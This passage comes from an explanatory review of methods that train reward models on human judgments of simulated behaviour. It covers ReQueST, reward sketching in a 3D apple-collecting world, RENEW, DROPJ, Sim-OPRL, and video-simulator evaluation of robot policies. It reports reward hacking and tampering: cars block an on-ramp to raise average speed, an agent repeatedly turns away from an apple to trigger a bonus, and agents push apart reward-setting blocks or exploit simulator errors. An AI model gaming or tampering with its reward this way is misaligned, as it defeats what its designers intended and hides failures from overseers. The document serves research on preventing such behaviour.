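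Even so, nobody would test bad treatments on patients with sepsis to ask 150 fewer questions. Pace and colleagues add that a hospital may prefer to show outside experts synthetic patients, because access to real records is tightly controlled.

### Looking for reward hacking before it happens

Reward hacking means finding behaviour that scores highly under the reward function but isn't what people want. A reward model is most likely to cause it where labels are missing, because the model still assigns a score there. In the navigation task, the reward model at one point wrongly predicted a high reward in the upper right corner, far from the goal. An agent maximising this predicted reward would have headed for the corner. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward reached the corner first, in simulation, and the labeller corrected the score before any agent acted on it.

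A designer can use this as a general check on a reward model. The designer has the program find the best behaviour it can under the current model and shows the result to a person. If the person thinks it is bad, the reward model needs more work.

The check is less effective when people only compare the suspicious behaviours with one another. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied hand-written reward functions that were slightly wrong. In one simulation, a fleet of autonomous cars earned reward for the average speed on a motorway, and learned to block the on-ramp so that no other cars could join. One method they compared asked about pairs of trajectories that both came from the system maximising the faulty reward, and a judge shown two clips of a blocked ramp has little opportunity to object to the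 blocking. Even a large number of answers did not give the method enough guidance to repair the fault.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead place each such trajectory beside one from a reference system, such as an imitation of human drivers. The contrast makes the fault visible, and their method mostly lowers the reward for behaviour the judge rejects and leaves the rest of the reward function unchanged. It matched or beat the alternatives in simulations of traffic, insulin treatment, pandemic lockdowns and a toy gardening task. Even a reference system with random settings was useful. ReQueST needs a reference less, because its user labels each step separately and can call a blocked ramp unsafe without seeing an open one.

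Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, apply a similar idea to language models. They train a system to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly, which combines ReQueST's searches for high reward and for disagreement. Some of the answers it found had no punctuation or contained random text, and still received high scores. Adding such answers to the training data as bad examples made the reward model harder to exploit. The method assumes that an answer with this pattern of scores is bad, which is usually right, but no person checks each answer.

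A search inside a learned simulator can find only the exploits that the simulator contains. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention agents that exploit a bug in their environment. If such a bug never appeared in the recordings, the simulator probably doesn't contain it, so the user sees nothing suspicious and the agent may discover the bug after deployment. The search may instead exploit the simulator's own errors, and the user then spends time rejecting behaviour that could never occur.

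### Who answered the queries

Every label in Reddy and colleagues' experiments came from a simulated labeller, so the paper shows that synthesised queries are informative if answered correctly, but doesn't test whether people can do that. The simulated labeller never got tired, hesitated over a strange image, or changed its standard between the first query and the last.

Simulated labels make sense for a first test of an algorithm because they let researchers repeat an experiment many times and compare methods without differences between human judges affecting the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who also used them, call this standard practice and say that collecting so many preferences from experts would have cost too much.

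But the comparison gives both methods perfect labels, so it leaves out human error, the factor most likely to separate synthesised queries from ordinary ones. ReQueST generates situations that are unfamiliar to its networks, and many of those will be unfamiliar to the user too. A method that samples everyday driving mostly produces scenes that people know how to judge. If people make more errors on the synthesised scenes, the comparison overstates ReQueST's advantage. ReQueST's three labels also don't include "I can't tell", so a confused user might well choose "neutral", which the reward model would treat as evidence that the situation is harmless.

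Liu and colleagues made their simulated labeller slightly more human by letting it skip pairs whose rewards were too close. They also drew each query's trajectories from different stages of the planning process, because trajectories from the final stage alone could look too similar for people to compare reliably. However, the labeller never made a mistake on the pairs it answered, and they list their use of synthetic preferences as a limitation. Their method also loses part of ReQueST's protection, because the agent acts in the real environment between rounds of queries, using an unfinished reward model.

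In a small experiment, other researchers did put ReQueST's queries to people. In *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) wanted a system to watch one demonstration of how to arrange some objects and then achieve the same goal from a different starting layout. Three participants each answered 30 queries from ReQueST and 30 from a new method called GEM, deciding whether the arrangement shown in each query met the goal. GEM's reward function led to good arrangements in the new layout, and ReQueST's did much worse.

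Human error is unlikely to explain the difference, because ReQueST also failed on eight similar tasks in which a program gave all the answers. GEM starts with useful assumptions, for example that rotating a pair of objects may leave their relationship unchanged, so it can draw many conclusions from one answer. Netanyahu and colleagues had also adapted ReQueST considerably by training it on the demonstration first, limiting it to single-step queries and two labels, "neutral" and "good", and replacing the learned simulator with the true one. The result counts against ReQueST's efficiency on this kind of task, but the participants never had to judge an inaccurate depiction or recognise a danger, and they were checking for a goal the researchers had given them, not expressing their own preference. Rahtz and colleagues later took on more of these difficulties when they asked contractors to judge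 trajectories from a learned simulator of a 3D world.

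## Human contractors judging a simulated apple collector

Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST in a first-person 3D world and gave people two jobs that programs had done in Reddy and colleagues' experiments: exploring the world to make recordings for the learned simulator, and judging the hypothetical behaviour the simulator generated.

### An arena with an edge and two red blocks

In the experiment, a video game built for the study takes the place of the real world, and the learned simulator imitates this game. An agent moves around an arena with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it, and the apple disappears. An episode lasts at most 900 steps, or about 15 seconds. The agent receives only a picture of 96 by 72 pixels.

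In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, and the episode ends if the agent falls off. The dangerous-blocks version is about tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward. The distance between two red blocks in the arena sets the reward that an ordinary learning agent receives. An agent that pushes them far apart can collect a high reward for the rest of the episode without eating anything, so any contact with a block counts as unsafe. Each version comes in three sizes, and the smallest is the hardest because the edge or the blocks are closest to the apples.

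Twenty contractors each explored the game for eight hours. The researchers told them to visit every part of the arena and look at things from many angles, without falling off or touching a block. The contractors made about 15,000 recordings, containing about 10 million frames in total. The researchers trained the learned simulator to match these recordings many steps ahead, so that scenes would stay consistent in long clips. Training took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

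### Drawing a curve over a clip

The contractors gave their judgments as reward sketches. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for recordings of real robots lifting and stacking objects. An annotator moves the mouse across a panel to run the video forwards or backwards, drawing a curve whose height shows how good each moment is. One annotator can score hundreds of frames a minute. According to Cabi and colleagues, sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments, but would be hard to use where speed matters or the movement repeats, as in walking.

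Rahtz and colleagues' clips were 50 frames long, which is less than a second of play. The contractors did not decide for themselves what was good, but followed a written scale:

| What the clip shows | Height of the curve |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| The agent close to an apple | 5 |
| The agent closer still | 7.5 |
| The agent very close to an apple | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a red block, or falling | −10 |
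| A picture too blurred to make out | 0 |

If an apple was near the edge, the edge took priority. Contractors could not use heights between 0 and −10, so they had to rate each place as either safe or as bad as possible. The researchers rescaled the heights to rewards between −1 and 1 and trained the reward model to reproduce them from single frames.

In the first round of sketches, a contractor spent eight hours on 500 clips of random movement. The program then searched the simulator for the behaviour that the new reward model scored highest and lowest, and in the second round a contractor spent two hours on 200 of those clips. The second round addresses a problem Cabi and colleagues had with their robots. Early reward models gave high scores to some unwanted behaviours, which the researchers called "delusions", and annotators could correct those scores only after a robot had acted out the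 behaviour.

The sketching took 10 person-hours, a sixteenth of the time spent on exploration. More sketching would probably have made little difference, because the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches.

### The bonus for eating

The scale rewards being near an apple, so the best strategy would be to walk up to one and stand there. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues wrote a rule that adds 100 points whenever the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The reward model should produce that pattern when the agent reaches an apple and the apple vanishes.

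The bonus is large enough to dominate the agent's plans. The agent picks the best of 128 sequences of 100 actions, carries out the first half, and then plans again. Rewards count 1% less with each step, so eating an apple after 20 steps earns about 82 points, more than the roughly 63 it could earn at most by standing beside one for a whole plan.

It also changed the balance between apples and danger, so that the researchers' code, rather than the contractors' judgment, determined how much risk an apple was worth. The contractors' instructions ranked avoiding the edge above eating, but a step at the edge costs only one point. By the same arithmetic, a plan to eat an apple at step 20 and spend the other 80 steps at the edge totals about 37, while a plan to look at a distant apple from safety for 100 steps totals 16.

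The agent sometimes exploited the rule to collect the bonus without eating. It would approach an apple, turn sharply away so that the apple left its view, and turn back to do it again. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues write in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, a blog post about the study, that ReQueST works with feedback entirely from real people. That is true of the sketches, and estimating the distance to an apple from pixels is the harder part of the problem, but the sketches alone would not have produced an agent that eats apples.

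### Fewer falls and fewer apples

In the cliff-edge arenas, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. The standard agent received the true score, with a point for each apple and a point off for each fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three on average. The task was not trivial, since an agent moving at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

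All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while recording the game. The researchers had not tried very hard to prevent these, and they suggest paying contractors to be more careful. They also removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new simulator on the rest and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, although its training had included no examples of a fall. This is probably because the scale penalises being near the edge, and careful explorers had recorded many views from there.

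In the arenas with red blocks, the standard agent mostly learned to push the blocks apart and barely collected apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. Its reward came from the sketches, so moving the blocks earned it no reward. It still touched them more often than its counterpart fell off the edge, because the blocks in the smaller arenas were hard to avoid on the way to the apples.

### Why "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" were not enough

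Rahtz and colleagues also tried the three labels from the original ReQueST. A contractor marked a moment as good when the agent ate an apple, unsafe when it was near the edge or a block, and neutral otherwise. The agent trained on these labels ate barely one apple per episode.

The reward model trained on labels had too few examples of the task to learn from, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips in the first round showed an apple being eaten. A sketch, by contrast, is informative whenever an apple is in view, because the curve rises as the agent approaches. Using three labels may also have made it harder to find informative clips, because the predicted reward hardly changes until the agent is about to eat. Rahtz and colleagues could not test this explanation because their label-based reward models were so poor.

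Even if a contractor had labelled all 500 clips correctly, the agent would have had little to learn from them, so this failure isn't evidence against judging hypothetical behaviour in general. It does mean that the form of the question matters as much as the accuracy of the answer. A form that works in a simple world with perfect labels from a program may not work in a more complex one.

### How far the sketches carried over

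The contractors judged only predicted frames, yet an agent trained on their judgments did well in the actual game. If the predicted frames had been badly wrong about the game, the agent would have walked past the apples or off the edge. This is indirect evidence that human judgments of hypothetical behaviour can be good enough to train on.

A direct test would have people sketch the same movement twice, once over the simulator's predicted frames and once over the game's true frames. Rahtz and colleagues report no such comparison, even in their appendices, though they had the material for it. One appendix shows predicted and true frames for the same 300 actions side by side, for readers to compare by eye. Another shows contractors' sketches, but only over predicted frames.

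The reward model also didn't have to score real frames from the game. It was trained on the simulator's slightly smeared apples, and when the agent plans, the reward model scores the simulator's predictions, which are also slightly smeared. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the agent could succeed even if people would have sketched the real frames differently. Suppose that apples look further away in the simulator than they are, and contractors sketch 5 where the real frame would merit 7.5. The agent would still prefer plans that bring it closer to the apples.

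The bonus depended on the sketches' exact heights, however, and these were less reliable. Cabi and colleagues had found that annotators largely agreed on which moments in a recording were better but often disagreed on the overall scale, so they trained their reward model mainly on the order of the moments. Rahtz and colleagues trained theirs on the heights themselves. If a contractor draws a 6 where the scale calls for an 8, the reward model's output may never reach the 0.7 that triggers the bonus. Rahtz and colleagues report that heights varied from sketch to sketch, partly through carelessness but mostly because distances to apples were hard to judge, especially in the simulator's blurry pictures.

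Other depiction errors were easy to see. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If no red blocks were visible at the start, the simulator generated them in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent where it would see them. Contractors were told to treat a half-visible apple as absent and to sketch 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening. An unreadable scene therefore received the same score as a blank wall, even if the agent was about to fall off the edge.

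The researchers also improved the result in ways that a real application could not. To find mistakes, they ranked the sketches by how badly a small reward model fitted them, corrected the faulty ones and repeated the process until they found no more. The reward model's accuracy on sketches it had not seen was a poor predictor of the agent's performance, so they chose the model's settings by running agents in the game and seeing which did best. With a real cliff, running those tests would bring back the accidents that ReQueST is meant to avoid.

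People might instead watch the finished agent in the simulator to decide whether it is safe to release. Rahtz and colleagues say this should be possible in principle, but their simulators did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the game closely enough.

Twenty people explored the game, but the study lists only one contractor for each round of sketches, so it can't show how much judges differ. The contractors applied a scale that someone else had written, so their sketches show how well they could see apples and edges in a blurry video rather than what they wanted. They had nothing at stake in either the game or the simulator, and scoring distance didn't require them to predict consequences. The study therefore tests depiction error under favourable conditions but barely tests hypothetical bias or foresight error.

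### Danger that can be seen coming

The method works best when people can see danger approaching, as with a cliff. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and after that it can't be saved. No careful recording shows a near-drop, so contractors have nothing to mark as −10.

Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording a robot dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator will generalise to porcelain. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest something similar, adding the example of a vehicle gently running into foam barriers. Alternatively, the agent may never need a warning because it keeps to behaviour that people scored highly, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. Keeping to such behaviour would not have been enough in the arena where red blocks stood between the agent and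 the apples.

People must also recognise the danger when they see it. This was easier for the contractors because their instructions named a single hazard and showed pictures of it. In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) gave 287 American construction workers a harder task. The workers, who had 13 years' experience on average, looked at photographs of building sites and were asked to report every hazard. Safety professionals had listed the hazards in advance. The workers spotted 60% of those involving gravity, such as unprotected edges, but only 15% of those involving pressure, 9% of chemical hazards and 5% of radiation hazards. Even if a learned simulator reproduced a site with toxic fumes perfectly, most judges would probably still call it safe.

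Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people can recognise danger in tasks of current practical interest, but they expect problems with future systems that tamper in ways people can't detect. Some of these problems already occur in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI system that wrote code and sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified defects that caused a visible failure, but when the code appeared to work, they often missed the defect and remained confident in their verdict.

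## Driving clips and maze runs from flawed learned simulators

Rahtz and colleagues' contractors could often see that the simulator had failed. A flaw can do more harm if it makes a behaviour look better than it is. *RENEW* illustrates this with two runs through a maze in a learned simulator. In one, the agent walks around a wall and reaches the goal in 7 steps, while in the other it passes through the wall and needs only 3. Someone asked to choose the better run may well pick the second, and so reward the agent for something impossible.

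### A short cut that doesn't exist

Suppose the agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The run through the wall scores 7 and the detour scores 3, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people prefer the run through the wall 98% of the time. In the real maze, the same three moves leave the agent against the wall with a score of −3.

The judge is right that arriving sooner is better. The harm from the verdict depends on what the reward model learns from it. If the reward model learns that early arrival is good, an agent with an accurate simulator will still walk around the wall, but if it learns that stepping into this wall is good, the agent may do that in reality too. An agent that plans with the flawed simulator will choose to step into the wall even if its reward model is perfect, because the simulator predicts that this is the fastest route.

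Researchers call this last problem model exploitation. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) call a simulator exploitable if one policy, or rule for choosing actions, does better than another in reality but worse in the simulator. They prove that this is almost unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large range of policies. Unless the simulator ranks all the policies in their real order, or gives them all the same value, it reverses the order of at least one pair. Limiting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't reliably prevent this.

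A reversed pair is harmless if the agent would never use either policy. However, an agent that searches for the highest predicted score tends to choose policies the simulator overrates. More recordings make such errors rarer, but *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that no amount of data makes a learned simulator a perfect copy of reality. Bhamidipaty and colleagues offer limited protection by calculating how far ahead an agent can plan before the simulator's errors could reverse a pair by more than a chosen margin.

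### Asking which run could really happen

*RENEW* proposes asking instead which of the same two runs is more physically realistic. A person who liked the short cut would probably now reject it, because it goes through a wall. Their answer trains the simulator without involving the reward model.

The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the value of a run with the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives it. For a single step with two possible outcomes, A and B, the formula becomes

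P(a person finds A more realistic than B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose an agent steps towards a wall, and the simulator assigns a 30% probability to stopping and 60% to passing through. The formula predicts that 33% of people would find stopping more realistic. When people choose stopping, training raises its probability and lowers that of passing through. If these probabilities reach 90% and 5%, the predicted share rises to 95%.

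In small puzzle games, a simulator taught from nothing in this way needed about a million comparisons to reach the accuracy that ordinary training achieved with 1,000 recorded steps. It needed more because a comparison shows only which of two guesses is better, while a recorded step shows the entire next situation. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per query. At that rate, a million comparisons would take between 800 and 1,400 hours.

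Repairing an existing simulator takes less work. The researchers trained several neural networks on the same maze and asked most of their questions about places where the networks' predictions differed. The table shows the percentage of moves that the simulator predicted correctly before and after 1,600 comparisons, which would take a person about two hours.

| Size of maze | Before | Questions spread evenly | Questions where the networks disagree |
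|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, spreading the questions evenly made the simulator less accurate, probably because the new training overwrote correct predictions. Targeted questions improved the simulator.

These results measure prediction accuracy, but not whether an agent stops exploiting the remaining errors. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of square and move, so at 97.2% accuracy about 11 could still be wrong, and a single error that leaves a gap in a wall may be enough for a short cut.

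### Can people judge realism?

A program supplied all the labels in these experiments by choosing whichever prediction was closer to the true next situation, which it knew. It could therefore rank two wrong predictions, whereas a person might call both impossible. The researchers limited each query to a single step because errors build up over longer runs and make those runs harder to compare. They list tests with human labels among the most important next steps.

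People can probably judge obvious errors well. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, note that people recognise physically implausible events within milliseconds. *RENEW* cites a collection of 67,000 human annotations as evidence that people judge such violations reliably. In *PhysInOne* (2026), 34 people ranked 801 AI-generated videos only by physical plausibility, and were told to rank teleportation and similar violations lowest. But they first watched a reference video showing how the objects should move. Someone judging a rare accident in a learned simulator would usually have no such reference.

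A clip with a subtler error may look entirely realistic. For example, a simulated car might grip a wet road slightly too well without anything vanishing or passing through another object. *RENEW* targets only coarse violations and leaves out detailed physics such as the flow of liquids.

People may not have to judge whether a video is realistic. Internò and colleagues built a program that told implausible videos from realistic ones with 98% accuracy on one test and 93% on another. A person would still need to judge which realistic behaviour is better.

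### Learning to drive from simulated clips

Kazantzidis and colleagues used human judgments in a method called DROPJ. They tested it on Car Racing, the video game in which Reddy and colleagues had tested ReQueST with a simulated labeller. They first recorded 600 episodes of the game, driving carefully most of the time but sometimes making deliberate mistakes, and trained a simulator on the recordings. A person then drove inside the simulator with the arrow keys for 10 episodes of about 30 seconds each, occasionally leaving the road on purpose. This took five minutes and produced clips of dangerous driving without putting anyone at risk.

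A program cut these drives into 20-step clips and paired them at random. For each pair, the labeller first said whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, it won automatically, and if neither was, the pair counted as a tie. If both were safe, the labeller said which was better, for example because the car covered more distance or took a sharp bend well.

The researchers call the safety answers "justifications" and use them to set how strongly a comparison affects the reward model. If a clip wins on safety, the model is trained to predict that choice with 100% probability, but if it wins for any other reason, the target is 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a difference in value of about 1.1, so widening the gap further wouldn't improve the fit. No finite difference gives 100%, so training keeps pushing the values of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

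Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that such reward models prioritise safety. Their argument shows that safety answers have a stronger influence during training, but it does not guarantee how the car will drive. The experiments do support the claim. With justifications, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than with preferences alone. It also scored lower than the best version trained without justifications, because it covered less new road.

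A conventional system that trained in the game itself, with access to the true score, scored higher still but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. DROPJ's only steps on the grass were the deliberate mistakes in the recordings.

In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the labellers also named the most serious hazard in each pair of clips. They marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it didn't hit anything before the clip ended. This foresight seems to have helped, because ordinary preferences now contributed to safety as well as speed.

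The researchers could shift the balance between hazards by changing the training targets. When potholes counted for more than grass, the car kept well clear of potholes even if it had to drive on the grass. Giving less weight to collisions with other cars also made the car hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them. The labellers' answers had not changed, so this trade-off came from the numbers the designers chose, much as the bonus for eating apples did in the 3D study.

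### A person at the wheel instead of a search program

DROPJ and ReQueST produce clips differently and collect different kinds of feedback on them. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kazantzidis and colleagues tested an intermediate version in which a person drove inside the simulator but then labelled single steps as good, unsafe or neutral, as in ReQueST. The table shows how much feedback each method used to reach its best result.

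| Method | Source of the clips | Answers | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Search program | 3,675 labels | 102 minutes |
| Intermediate version | Person driving | 2,205 labels | 61 minutes |
| DROPJ | Person driving | 500 comparisons | 66 minutes |

ReQueST's user also had to wait about four hours in total, because the search took more than three minutes to produce each 50-step clip and the best result needed 75 clips.

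The effect on the driving is less certain. The intermediate version scored higher than ReQueST at every number of labels, but the difference between their best cars was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and they spent similar amounts of time on the grass. DROPJ did significantly better than the intermediate version on both measures, so much of its advantage seems to come from asking for comparisons and reasons. These tests used ten drives per trained car, so they don't show how much the results would vary between labellers.

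The human driver's clips were also more varied, with a diversity score of 25.6 against 14.4 for ReQueST. ReQueST still reached a few situations that the driver never visited. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these were probably rare and not a priority. That is a weak argument where safety is concerned, because a search for high predicted reward can expose a fault in the reward model that nobody has thought of, and that a driver therefore wouldn't know to demonstrate. They also suggest letting a person drive first and then running the search once or twice to look for gaps, which is a better idea.

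### Fewer recordings and different colours

To find out how much a poor simulator matters, Kazantzidis and colleagues built two more, one from 25 recordings and one from 10, instead of 600. They repeated the simulated driving and the comparisons with each.

With 25 recordings, the simulator could barely reproduce a bend. Even so, the car trained with justifications drove only slightly worse than before and could handle bends in the actual game, probably because labellers could still see whether the car was on the road or the grass, which was most of what they needed to know. With 10 recordings, the car could manage only trivial driving. The researchers put this down to planning, because the simulator no longer predicted what the car's actions would do.

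The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the same simulator generated the clips and planned the driving. A cleaner test would show people clips from the poor simulator and have the car plan with the good one. If the car then drove well, that would show the poor clips had not spoiled people's judgments.

The car's planning method may also have protected it from model exploitation. It chose among just 15 sensible sequences of actions, such as driving straight on or braking, looked at most 15 steps ahead, and planned again after four steps. These limits give an agent little opportunity to find flaws in the simulator that it could exploit. A more powerful planner might drive better with an accurate simulator but worse with a flawed one.

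Another failure occurred even though the labels were correct. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. The labellers had rewarded staying on the road, and the reward model had most likely learned to reward grey and penalise green. Both rules fit every clip the labellers saw, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have revealed the difference. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest varying the colours, textures and lighting in the recordings from the start.

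### Wrong answers and skipped clips

Kazantzidis and colleagues also changed some of the answers at random to imitate human mistakes. Mistakes did little harm to DROPJ when both clips were safe. Altering 60% of these answers lowered its score somewhat, but the car still stayed off the grass almost entirely. Mistakes did far more harm in safety-critical answers, where at least one clip showed something unsafe. DROPJ was somewhat robust when up to 10% of these answers were wrong, but its performance collapsed when more than 15% were.

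Only two people labelled clips for DROPJ. The first provided the answers used in the main results, and the second went through the same 600 pairs independently. Both skipped 172 of them. The table shows the results for the rest.

| | Safety-critical pairs | Pairs with two safe clips |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 287 | 75 |
| Different answers | 6 | 22 |
| Only one person answered | 32 | 6 |

Where both labellers answered, they disagreed on 2% of the safety-critical pairs and 23% of the others. The 2% is well below the level at which DROPJ collapsed, but it leaves out the hardest cases. On 210 of the 600 pairs (35%), at least one labeller gave no answer. Some of these pairs contained hallucinations, the researchers' term for objects or distortions that the simulator had invented. Others were awkward to compare, such as when one car was driving onto the grass and the other was coming off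 it. If the labellers had been forced to judge every pair, they would probably have disagreed more.

The two people could also have agreed and both been wrong about the game. They watched the same clips, so if the simulator had drawn part of the kerb as road, both might have called it safe. Random mistakes partly cancel out across many situations, but a flaw like this would always bias the answers in the same direction. It could teach the car to drive on the kerb even if it affected far fewer than 15% of the answers.

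Skipping a clip is also a judgment of its realism, which DROPJ discards. Skipping keeps confused answers from affecting the reward model, but it doesn't correct the simulator, which the car still uses to plan. A designer could keep these judgments and use them to repair the simulator, as *RENEW* does with its comparisons.

The second labeller's car scored about as well as the first labeller's and also stayed off the grass. It drove close to the edge slightly more often, probably because the second labeller had treated most borderline clips as safe. A small difference between two people's judgments of simulated clips seems to have carried over to driving in the game. But the game was itself a computer stand-in for the real world, and neither person had anything at stake. Kazantzidis and colleagues name a laboratory robot as a natural next test.

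### Why a program couldn't take their place

Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that a simulated labeller can't judge clips from their simulator. The game calculates its score from exact information, such as which patches of road the car has already touched. The learned simulator contains only compressed images, so the game's scoring rule doesn't work on it.

A programmer can partly get around this problem by training a neural network on many scored recordings to estimate the score from the simulator's output. Kazantzidis and colleagues mention that earlier work on ReQueST used this type of labeller. But the network's estimate is only a guess when the picture is distorted, and it can't show how people would react to the distortion.

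The difficulty disappears when a situation is a list of meaningful quantities, such as a position on a grid, because a program can then score any simulated run, even an impossible one. Pace and colleagues obtained the labels for their method, Sim-OPRL, this way.

### Staying away from uncertain predictions

Sim-OPRL keeps both the queries and the final agent away from situations that the simulator predicts poorly. It doesn't repair the simulator or rely on people to skip bad clips. MoP-RL, an earlier method by Liu and colleagues, instead gave the agent a bonus for unfamiliar situations to make it explore. Liu and colleagues point out that one simulator can serve many users with different preferences. However, all of those users then judge clips with the same flaws.

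Pace and colleagues train five versions of the simulator and five reward models on different samples of the data. The final agent then maximises

predicted reward − λ₁ × disagreement between reward models − λ₂ × disagreement between simulators

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how cautious it is. In the maze, a run through the wall would lose points if some of the simulators predicted that the wall would stop the agent. If none of the recordings showed anyone walking into a wall, all five might make the same mistake, and there would be no penalty.

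Caution can also lead an agent to choose the worse action. In an example by Pace and colleagues, one action succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%. The simulator estimates 50% for both, with a margin of error of 40 percentage points for the first and 10 for the second. In the worst case, the first action succeeds 10% of the time and the second 40%. A cautious agent therefore picks the second and succeeds half as often as it could have.

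The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. With high probability, the agent falls short of the best possible performance by no more than

a × C / √(number of recorded steps) + b / √(number of comparisons)

Here C measures how poorly the recordings cover the best behaviour, and a and b depend mainly on the task and on how many different simulators and reward functions the program considers. (The full formula also contains logarithms that change slowly.) Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged. If the recordings account for a shortfall of 10 points, guaranteeing a total shortfall of at most 15 takes about four times as many comparisons as guaranteeing at most 20, and no number of comparisons can guarantee less than 10. The agent might still do better than the guarantee if errors in the simulator and the reward model happen to cancel.

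When people compare recorded behaviour, the second term contains an additional factor, which is large if the recordings rarely show the best behaviour. The theoretical case for asking people about hypothetical behaviour is that simulated queries remove this factor, because the program can generate the behaviour each query requires.

However, Pace and colleagues' guarantee assumes that people compare simulated runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the same true reward function that defines success in reality. The theorem therefore requires people to judge a run the same way whether it is simulated or real. The experiments met this condition automatically because the true reward function supplied the labels. If people were more tolerant of a risky treatment for a simulated patient than for a real one, the guarantee would no longer hold.

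## Robots judged on screen and in the room

Robotics offers the most direct tests of whether people judge simulated and real behaviour alike. Researchers can generate a video of what a robot would do, have someone judge whether it succeeded, and then have the real robot attempt the same task. They can also compare how people judge a robot on a screen with how they judge the same robot in person.

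### When people score the videos

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested eight versions of a policy that Google DeepMind had trained to control a two-armed robot. As a learned simulator, they used the video generator Veo 2, which they had trained further on recordings of robots. It starts from pictures taken by the robot's four cameras and generates what the cameras would record as the arms move. The policy responds to the generated pictures as it would to real ones, until the video is eight seconds long.

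The researchers combined five tabletop tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, with different layouts and instructions to make 80 test cases. People watched the videos and marked each one as a success or a failure. For comparison, the study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The ranking of the eight versions based on the videos was accurate, and the predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were lower.

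Two measures of this kind of agreement are common. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, even if all the predictions are too low. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures mistakes in the order. For each policy, it takes the pairs that the videos put in the wrong order and finds the largest real difference among them, then averages these differences over all the policies. An MMRV of 0 means a perfect ranking. Suppose three policies have these success rates:

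| Policy | On the robot | In the videos |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 45% |
| C | 20% | 10% |

The correlation is 0.95 and the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. Both look excellent, although B wrongly ranks first in the videos and the success rates there are 10 to 30 percentage points too low. Choosing B instead of A does little harm, because their real success rates are close. The low rates matter more if a factory requires a success rate of at least 50%, because it would wrongly reject A and B based on the videos.

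Choromanski and colleagues also used an image editor to change the scenes, then rebuilt them with real objects. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For their strongest policy, the videos correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least and the unfamiliar objects most (correlation 0.86, MMRV 0.06). The videos also suggested why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, the robot headed for a more familiar banana.

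Some of the edited scenes contained hazards. In one video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors inside. The researchers reproduced these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is good evidence that generated videos can reveal real dangers, but a few confirmed examples don't show how many dangers the videos miss.

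The most obvious false images involved contact with objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a more misleading error, in which learned simulators show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. People judged videos of 240 action sequences from four policies, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the outcomes in a conventional physics simulator, not on a physical robot. For the existing simulators, the results roughly followed the line

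success rate in the videos = 0.919 × true success rate + 8.7 percentage points

A policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The overestimate is largest for the worst policies, so it doesn't cancel out when policies are compared. An improved simulator reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

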